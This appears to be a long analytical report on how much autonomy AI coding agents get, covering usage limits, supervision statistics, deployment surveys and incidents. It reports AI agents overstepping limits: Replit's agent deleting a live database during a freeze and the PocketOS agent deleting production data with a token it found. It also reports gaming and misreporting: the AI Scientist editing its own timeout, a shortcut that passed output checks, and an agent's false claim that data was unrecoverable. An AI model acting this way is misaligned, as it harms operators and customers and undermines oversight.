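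Anthropic has loosened its usage limits overall, with some reversals. In May it doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code and stopped reducing it at peak hours for individual subscribers. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes these changes to new computing capacity, including a data centre with more than 220,000 processors. A week later the company raised weekly limits by 50 per cent as a temporary offer, which it extended four times by mid-August. Reece (2026) quotes the notice ending the offer, which set the weekly limit permanently at 25 per cent above the standard level from 14 September. That is 17 per cent below the August limit. At the end of October Anthropic began lifting the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to the $200 plan, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The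 weekly allowance stayed the same, so an agent can use it up faster but can't do more work in a week.

These percentages are hard to translate into amounts of work. Megalaa and colleagues note that a provider can change a plan unannounced by altering how much of the allowance each kind of token uses. They also think competition has kept limits higher. OpenAI repeatedly reset its customers' usage meters early, which helped Codex win users and, in their view, pushed Anthropic to retreat from planned cuts.

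### What step limits, caps and timeouts leave out

A weekly limit protects the provider, but customers who pay by use have to protect themselves, and a case from May 2026 shows how badly they can fail. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a hobbyists' network, to scan it. Lan Tian dealt with the agent as it happened and published the chat logs.

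InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent a deadline and full access to an Amazon cloud account. The agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with supporting services, and applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. Amazon eventually reduced it to $1,894. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

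A step limit would have helped only if it had been very low. It restricts how often the agent calls the model, regardless of what each call does, and a single step can rent five large servers. It also limits token use only loosely, since the 400th step in the earlier example reads about 41 times as many tokens as the first. Step limits work best against an agent that gets stuck in a loop, as AutoGPT did, when each step costs little.

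A cap on token spending would not have covered the server charges, because the operator owed those to the cloud provider. Amazon lets customers set budgets for its cloud, but InfoQ reports that its billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so a budget that relies on those figures can take effect after the money is spent. The same delay hurt a three-person agency whose cloud bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Thieves stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 of model use in one day. That case did not involve a runaway agent, but a budget alert would have been just as late in catching one.

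A cap also has to stop an agent's work once it is reached. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software company Maxio, discovered that one of his agents had wasted $1,000 of tokens over a weekend. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, that the sum was "not that much" but "pretty annoying". Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, adds that Jenkins had set the agent's prepaid balance to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The balance therefore did not stop the agent. GitHub gives its business customers a similar choice when their credits run out: they can cap spending or let agents continue at the published rates.

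A timeout limits how long an agent runs but not how much it does in that time. In ten minutes, an agent can start servers that are billed by the hour and keep running after the agent stops, until somebody turns them off. A short timeout can also end a slow job that was going well.

Other automatic stops respond to a pattern in the agent's behaviour. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends limiting retries and giving each tool a circuit breaker, which cuts off access after repeated failures. This suits an agent that keeps calling a broken service. On DN42 the commands worked, so a circuit breaker would not have counted each new set of servers as a failure.

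InfoQ advises controlling what the agent can buy. A customer can give the agent its own cloud account, with a rule that blocks large servers. Amazon's activity log also records a new server within minutes, so an alert tied to the log can arrive long before the cost appears on the bill. These measures would have prevented most of the DN42 charge, but the customer has to know beforehand which purchases would be unreasonable.

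### Whether scarce capacity calls for a supervisor

Limited capacity is a good reason to meter agents but a weak reason to have a person supervise them. A permission prompt slows an agent down, but the delay depends on how quickly someone answers, not on how much computing the next step will use. The person approving a command usually can't tell how many tokens it will use. A price per token ties the charge directly to usage and works without anyone present.

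The providers' own decisions also suggest that human supervision isn't there to save capacity. They changed allowances and prices and, in Anthropic's case, bought more capacity, but none of these measures required anyone to watch an agent. After Anthropic's April ruling, customers could still leave OpenClaw running unattended if they paid by the token. The timing of auto mode is stronger evidence. Anthropic made it the default for individual and Team subscribers in August and, Vonk reports, warned four days later that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. If Anthropic had relied on approval prompts to hold down demand, it would have had good reason to keep them that month.

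Metering is harder where nobody charges for use. Members of DN42, a volunteer network, run their own small servers and had no usage fees to charge the agent's operator. They banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could take part. Capacity may not have been their main concern, since the agent had also taken up a good deal of their time, but they had few other ways to ration use.

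The operator's side of the case better supports human approval. Anyone who read the plan would probably have questioned five 48-processor servers for a hobby project, and one approval before the purchase would have been enough. That is a reason to involve a person in a few expensive commitments, and it would apply even if Amazon had unlimited servers to rent.

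## How much freedom people give their agents in practice

Users start with the default level of supervision, but many change it. Until August 2026, Claude Code required most users to approve its commands, and by then a large share had found ways to stop the approval prompts. Records of real sessions show how people divide work with an agent, and they can be used to test the argument that models could already handle more freedom than people give them.

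### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy used data from Claude Code and from the company's API, where customers build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could examine only individual tool calls on the API because it had no reliable way to link them into sessions.

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people returned to work after the holidays, probably with more narrowly defined tasks.

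Other data show much the same range. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters, but the figures don't depend on Anthropic's own records.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's data to add up the time that each person's Codex agents spent working on 11 June. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been averaging about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Over a week, 28.6 per cent of the company's users had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds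 of users never ran two at once. A person with five agents can hardly follow each command, so those employees have to supervise by checking results and relying on sandboxes and automated review.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so no second model was approving actions in these users' place. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted full automatic approval from the start.

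Interruptions rose as well, from 5 per cent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action beforehand and can refuse it at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the records whether anyone was watching during the turns that weren't interrupted. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

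*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September, and 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common causes were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
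|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
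| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The 17 per cent of interruptions for slow or excessive work come closest to a runaway process, though mostly a mild one. Users interrupted nearly twice as often to correct the agent or tell it something it didn't know. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons for intervening. Sixty-five per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command, though one such command can do more damage than many misunderstandings.

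It is less clear how much users can rely on the agent to stop itself. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often, in about 4.5 per cent of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent. They note that their figure for clarification requests is much lower than Anthropic's. The two groups of users differ, and auto mode, which became available during their study period, discourages such requests.

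In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users mostly corrected the agent after it had finished a turn. They rejected the work, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted the agent.

### What agents do through the API

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

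That 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 actions, and about 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement. The percentages alone don't show how much these two groups overlap. People might check irreversible actions most carefully, or agents might take many of them with nobody present.

The estimate that 73 per cent of calls had human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, if an agent was sorting customer messages, Claude could mistake one of them for a supervisor's instruction. This makes 73 per cent an upper bound on the involvement visible in the calls. But businesses using the agents may have employees who review the work later, in a system that Anthropic can't observe. Some of the riskiest actions, including apparent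 thefts of data, were probably security tests.

Human involvement was also lower on harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People may therefore supervise less closely on tasks where mistakes are harder to spot.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where tests can catch many errors and developers can usually reverse a change. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits files 200 times is 200 times as likely to appear as an agent that makes one bank transfer. The low share of irreversible actions is therefore weak evidence about agents in finance or medicine.

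### Whether models have unused autonomy

Anthropic concluded from its study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it called a "deployment overhang". One reason was that the longest turns grew steadily across model releases, whereas growth driven only by better models would have come in jumps. Another was that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Finally, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50 per cent success rate, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

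The comparison with METR is the weakest of these, and Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a task would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that does five hours of human work in 20 minutes has a 20-minute turn, so a faster model would shorten turns even if people were delegating harder tasks. METR also tested the model without human interaction or real-world consequences, and a success rate of one in two would be poor for a system that charges customers.

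Better models could also explain the staff data. If the models improved between August and December, people would have had less to correct and could have given the agent more freedom for that reason. Freedom would then have increased in step with ability, without any overhang.

Better evidence comes from people who use similar models differently. OpenAI's employees run far more agents in parallel than its customers do, and Johnston and colleagues take this as evidence that adoption depends on more than what a model can do. The employees also have no usage limits, receive training and work close to the people who build the product. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude usage found that how much decision-making users left to Claude also varied by product. Claude rated this on a scale from 1 to 5, and among conversations with Sonnet models, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than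 in Anthropic's chat and office-work products. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in those products and a single prompt in Claude Code.

How much an agent does also depends on the user's knowledge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions. A prompt from someone who appeared to be a novice at the task led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. Among novices, 15 per cent of sessions showed clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent among users of intermediate skill or above. The same model can therefore work well for longer when the user directs it better. This supports a limited version of the overhang, in which many people could delegate more if they had the right tools and knew the subject well.

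OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (Johnston and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. The paper advises treating these figures as a guide to the trend rather than precise measurements, because a model estimated how long the work would take a human, using a 0.1 per cent sample of users. A single such request in a month is enough for a user to be counted, whether or not the agent completed it.

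None of this shows that more freedom would be safe. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues used a program that scans code for security weaknesses and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually all the code that the developer kept. They found 0.15 when person and agent shared the writing, and 0.12 when the person wrote everything. Agents may have worked on different kinds of projects, which could explain part of the gap. But users objected to the agent's work about equally often in all three groups, so frequent correction did not remove the difference.

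### Why users reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 data, but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They are thus 13 times as likely to reject a plan as a single action.

A 97 per cent approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer assesses every request it receives and still approves about 99 per cent. Other findings provide the evidence of inattention. In one trial, most testers approved a planted dangerous command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was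 still 61 per cent.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were an exception. They less often approved destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive files without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission prompt often shows only a command, and the user has to predict its effects in the middle of other work.

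A plan is easier to judge than a command because it concerns choices the user already has views on. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. If an agent proposes to restart the billing service at noon and then re-run every failed charge, an engineer can object to the time and ask it to exclude customers who have since paid another way. If the agent later requests approval for a database command containing 300 account numbers, the engineer is unlikely to notice that one is wrong.

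The gap suggests that people are most useful when they decide the goal, the scope and the few steps that matter most, while sandboxes and automated checks handle routine commands. It doesn't show that approving a plan is enough. Users may reject plans over design preferences that have little to do with safety, and an agent can carry out a good plan badly.

Many users had stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic changed the default. According to its August data, 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. As of June, 5 per cent of users of the command-line version had a standing rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules almost as broad. Overall, 62 per cent of users had either bypassed the checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A sandbox would have been a safer way to avoid the prompts, but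 Anthropic's engineers describe it as high-maintenance because users have to configure it for each new capability.

Some people return to manual approval when their work affects others. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each tool call when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets agents run overnight but reads every code review before it goes to another team. These accounts fit the view that people stay involved when agents work on shared systems, but Anthropic chose them to promote its product. The view has less support in Wu and colleagues' broader sample, where developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

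Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66 per cent mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it. Limits on what the agent can do or access came up in 34 per cent, and ways to contain or undo mistakes in 19 per cent. So for most of these developers, better containment would not be enough if the agent still got the work wrong.

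## What builders and deployers say about why they limit agents

Before users can approve or reject anything, the teams that build agents for insurers, human resources departments and cloud engineers decide how far each agent can go before a person has to step in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects their reasons. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and gathered 306 valid survey responses, of which 86 concerned agents already in production or a pilot. Most questions drew far fewer than 86 answers:

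| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 deployed systems |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 deployed systems |
| Agent follows a workflow fixed in advance | 80% | 20 case studies |
| Team relies on people to evaluate the output | 74% | 31 deployed systems |
| Team uses another model to evaluate the output | 52% | 31 deployed systems |
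| Agent mainly serves the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 deployed systems |
| Agent retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 29 deployed systems |
| Team ranks technical performance as its hardest challenge | 38% | 29 deployed systems |

The 68 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way even in a random sample, and the 38 per cent figure about 18, but this sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their own professional networks and at technical events about agents, and 15 of the 20 case studies came from late-stage or mature organisations. Agents that teams had abandoned were unlikely to be counted among the deployed systems.

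### Why builders stop an agent after a few steps

Ten steps would be enough for the billing repair if the agent's first diagnosis was right, but they would leave little room for a second attempt. Pan and colleagues found looser limits when they included prototypes and research systems, which more often ran for tens of steps or had no set limit. They conclude that teams tighten control when they put an agent into production. That is plausible, but they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time.

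Interviewees gave three reasons for limiting steps: the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and delay. The first two are about reliability. An agent may plan the same task differently on two runs, so a team that has tested one route can't be sure the agent will take it again. Errors also accumulate. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and the agent never corrects itself, it has a 90 per cent chance of completing five steps without an error, 82 per cent for ten steps, and 36 per cent for 50. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the decline is usually less steep, but a person who checks the work after five steps still has fewer errors to fix than one who checks later.

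Delay matters to fewer teams. Only five of the 20 case studies involved agents that had to respond immediately, including voice agents that have to keep up with human conversation. In other cases, interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as handing the task to a colleague. A team that caps an agent's steps to save time would want the cap even if the agent never made a mistake, so some of the limits in the survey may have little to do with supervision.

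Many teams also restrict what the agent can decide. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the builders laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One insurance company's AI agent looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. It decides how to do each part but can't change the objective or skip ahead. Interviewees said they preferred this arrangement because they could control it and experts could check the work along the way.

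Experts have to check the work because most of these agents get no quick signal that they are wrong. A coding agent can compile its program and run tests, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may appear only weeks later, as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. Some teams also use a second model to check answers. It scores its confidence in each answer, and the team sends low-confidence answers to experts along with a random sample of the rest. Every interviewed team that used a model to judge answers also used human review.

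The 74 per cent figure for human evaluation includes experts who checked answers during development, and respondents could name several methods, so it does not show how many agents had a person watching them at work. The step counts are more direct evidence of supervision, but they are out of date. Pan and colleagues finished their interviews in November 2025, months before Codex and Claude Code began using a second model to approve actions. A team that allowed ten steps then may allow many more with a 2026 model.

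These answers seem to count against shared infrastructure as the main reason for supervision, although the survey was about what makes agents hard to build, not why people supervise them. Interviewees explained their step limits by what the agent might get wrong and how long it would take. Among survey respondents, 38 per cent ranked technical performance as their top challenge, compared with 17 per cent for compliance and user trust and 3 per cent for transparency and governance. No category covered damage to other people's systems, and a team that had already prevented such damage would have no reason to call it a challenge. Technical performance also included limits on computing resources, so it could contain some worries about cost.

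### How teams keep mistakes away from live systems

The builders' precautions support the shared-infrastructure explanation more strongly than the reasons they give. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates failures in live services, much as in the billing repair, but it stops after writing a bug report and proposing a plan, and engineers decide whether to carry the plan out. Read-only access prevents the agent from interrupting a service that other people are using when its diagnosis is wrong, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

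Three teams ran their agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. A fourth built a wrapper, software that lets the agent request certain operations without direct access to the production system. A fifth gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found this hard to enforce because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

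Teams also wrote limits into the agent's standing instructions. Of 33 deployed systems, 12 per cent had instructions longer than 10,000 tokens, and interviewees said instructions tend to grow as a team adds guardrails and exceptions. Written rules are weaker than read-only access, because an agent can misread a rule but can't change a database it has no permission to write to.

Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent moves software to a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox that mirrors the real environment, and its changes reach the shared code only after automated checks. The team's willingness to leave it alone on an isolated copy fits the shared-infrastructure explanation. But tests could also establish whether the migration worked, so the case doesn't show whether isolation alone would have been enough.

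Other findings fit the explanation less well. Companies often start with agents for their own employees, even though these agents may work close to internal databases that whole departments use. Pan and colleagues say this is because an expert is on hand to correct mistakes and because errors inside the company usually do less harm. Companies set tighter rules for agents that serve customers, such as a fixed order of actions and human approval at critical steps. The limits seem to depend on who an error would harm and whether someone can catch it first. Most of the deployed systems also retrieved confidential data. Companies evidently let agents read data that matters to other people, but are more cautious about letting them change it.

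Unreliable models are more likely to make mistakes, which do more damage in shared systems. Many teams worried about reliability and also made their agents read-only, so their answers don't show whether either concern alone would have led them to limit their agents.

### What it takes to check an agent's work

The two concerns would be easier to separate if an agent worked on isolated data but no simple test could show whether its results were right. Fieldwork that Data & Society published in July 2026 comes close to this case. Its researchers observed a computational biology lab where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The lab designed the tasks to be run repeatedly, so a failed run wasted little besides time and tokens. The question was whether an agent could do the work in a way scientists would accept.

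One task used tracking data from fruit flies filmed while a small light switched on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the same shortcut could fail badly on another set of flies.

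This kind of auditing can take longer than the task justifies. In a separate study that Data & Society cites, researchers asked five cooperating agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log. Asking an agent to explain its actions afterwards is quicker but unreliable, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

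Monitoring an agent while it works adds time pressure, so the person needs to know beforehand what to look for. In another of the lab's tasks, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plots the positions of both. If the two lines don't rise and fall in opposite phase, something has gone wrong before the labelling begins. Only someone who knows how flies walk could devise this check, and it still misses some errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks normal.

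The lab reviewed its runs afterwards rather than following them continuously, so the example shows what a person would need to monitor an agent but provides little evidence of how well live monitoring works.

Steering, the third practice in the study, happens before the agent starts. The user limits the agent's access and spending and explains how to do the task. The lab's team debated how much to explain. A sparse prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a detailed one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt but used more tokens with the detailed one. The detailed prompt also required a scientist to work out much of the method, which is part of what a user hopes to delegate.

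Limits set in advance to stop a runaway process also have to be enforced from outside the files that the agent can edit. Data & Society describes an episode from testing The AI Scientist, the research system that Feng and colleagues placed at L5. Its developers had capped how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the cap, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

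Neither of the two common explanations for limiting agents covers the fruit fly error. The agent did not put a colleague's data at risk or run out of control, but somebody still had to check its work because a correct-looking answer hid a bad method. These cases come from one lab whose job is to look for failures, so they show how such errors arise but not how often.

Data & Society goes further and argues that agents will always need human oversight, because some failures are inevitable and people grow complacent as agents become more reliable. The lab's experience supports a narrower conclusion. A person had to discover that the agent had skipped the calculation for each fly, but the team could then write a test for that shortcut instead of checking for it by hand. People could then focus on new tasks, where nobody yet knows what the agent will get wrong.

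Such attention costs money, and Data & Society wants the companies that deploy agents to pay for it. It recommends that these companies decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or order a rerun, and that they give those people enough time and training. Otherwise, users take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

### What executives say they prohibit

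Surveys of executives cover more organisations than the lab study but give less detail about how anyone supervises an agent. In the third quarter of 2025, while Pan and colleagues were still conducting interviews, 61 per cent of the leaders in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) said they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45 per cent a quarter earlier. The share who had a person validate an agent's outputs, but not each of its actions, rose from 25 to 42 per cent. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least some leaders required human oversight without requiring approval of every action.

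The same survey contains some of the best support for the view that companies supervise agents because of the data the agents can reach. Sixty-three per cent of respondents said they did not allow agents to access sensitive data without human oversight, and KPMG's *Q4 AI Pulse* reported 60 per cent the following quarter. But sensitive data is not always shared. A medical file may be sensitive even if only one doctor uses it, and a company may want a person involved to protect the patient's privacy, not to keep the file intact for colleagues.

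By September 2026, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* was reporting that organisations had begun to use agents more widely and that 49 per cent had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not make decisions autonomously. Only 62 per cent were building, testing or deploying agents, so some of those that had not defined such scenarios may have had nothing to prohibit yet. KPMG's summary for the technology industry similarly describes companies as "establishing clear safeguards around higher-risk use cases for autonomous agents". The technology survey covers senior leaders at US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, so it provides little evidence about smaller firms.

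A ban on certain decisions is different from a rule about shared systems. A company could let an agent restart the billing service, which every customer depends on, but forbid it to refund a single customer without approval. The restart affects more people, but the refund commits the company's money, and the company may want an employee to be accountable for it. High-risk scenarios can include damage to shared databases, but they can also include any decision that would be costly or embarrassing to get wrong.

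The evidence on runaway spending is mixed. In September, 43 per cent of organisations in KPMG's survey enforced budgets for tokens or computing, and 74 per cent required a cost review before approving a project. Technology Magazine's *While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (2026), citing KPMG's global survey from the previous quarter, reports that nearly half of business leaders had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. However, those agents may have been too expensive even if their spending was under control.

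Companies are using more agents despite the restrictions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Executives disagree about whether controls have kept up. In KPMG's September survey, 73 per cent were confident that they could manage AI risks at scale, up from 57 per cent the quarter before. The same month, EY (2026) reported from its survey of senior AI executives that companies were deploying autonomous systems faster than they were developing controls. Both firms sell advice to companies, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

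Executives in these surveys also describe their own companies' policies, which employees may not follow closely. A company can forbid agents from issuing refunds without approval, but an agent still makes the decision in practice if the employee who has to approve each refund is as inattentive as many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey.

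## Incidents on systems that agents shared with other people

A few incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to follow step by step. They show what happens when an agent reaches something it should have left alone, whereas surveys of executives record only what companies intend. In some, the person who lost data published an account and the company that ran the software replied. In others, an AI company reported on its own agents.

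### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a platform on which people build and run software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was trying it and posting about it on X. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces a Fast Company interview with Replit's chief executive about what happened next. According to the interview, Lemkin had by then built his whole app on Replit, including its database of executive contacts, and had been working with the agent for nine days.

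Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data included records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent still had write access to the database.

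The cause of the deletion is less clear. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it had "destroyed months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app with it for only nine days. The agent also said that the data was gone for good. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent's confession got a lot of press attention, but it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

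Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. In a post that NDTV reproduces, he said the company had begun separating development databases from production databases, which live services use, "to prevent this categorically". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* also lists a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but cannot run commands without approval.

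The SaaStr incident is a weak example of harm to other people. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page names Lemkin's own organisation as the party harmed. The executives listed in the deleted database might have suffered from a leak, but they had little to lose from a temporary deletion. Lemkin was also directing the agent himself and had asked to approve its changes, so it was not working alone.

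### PocketOS and the borrowed token

Separate databases did not protect PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost production data on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the data while doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

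The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do this, it used a token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the production database was gone, and as far as Crane could tell, its backups were too.

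Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This guess may or may not have led to the request, but the rest of Crane's account doesn't depend on it. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent quoted one of these rules in its statement. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

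Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The restored database lacked accounts for some of PocketOS's newer customers, although the payment system was still billing them. Neither the drivers nor the rental companies had any say in how PocketOS used agents, so this case supports the shared-infrastructure explanation much better than the Replit case does.

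Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reporting that Railway recovered the database with all the customer's data. Crane confirmed this, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. But Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about two of the causes.

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each one gave complete control. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope because the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from production. But Abdelwahab mentions no way to allow changes to domains while forbidding the deletion of volumes, the restriction that would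 have suited Crane's purpose.

They also disagree about backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deleted all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The data was eventually recovered from the offsite copy, but too late to help the rental companies on Saturday morning.

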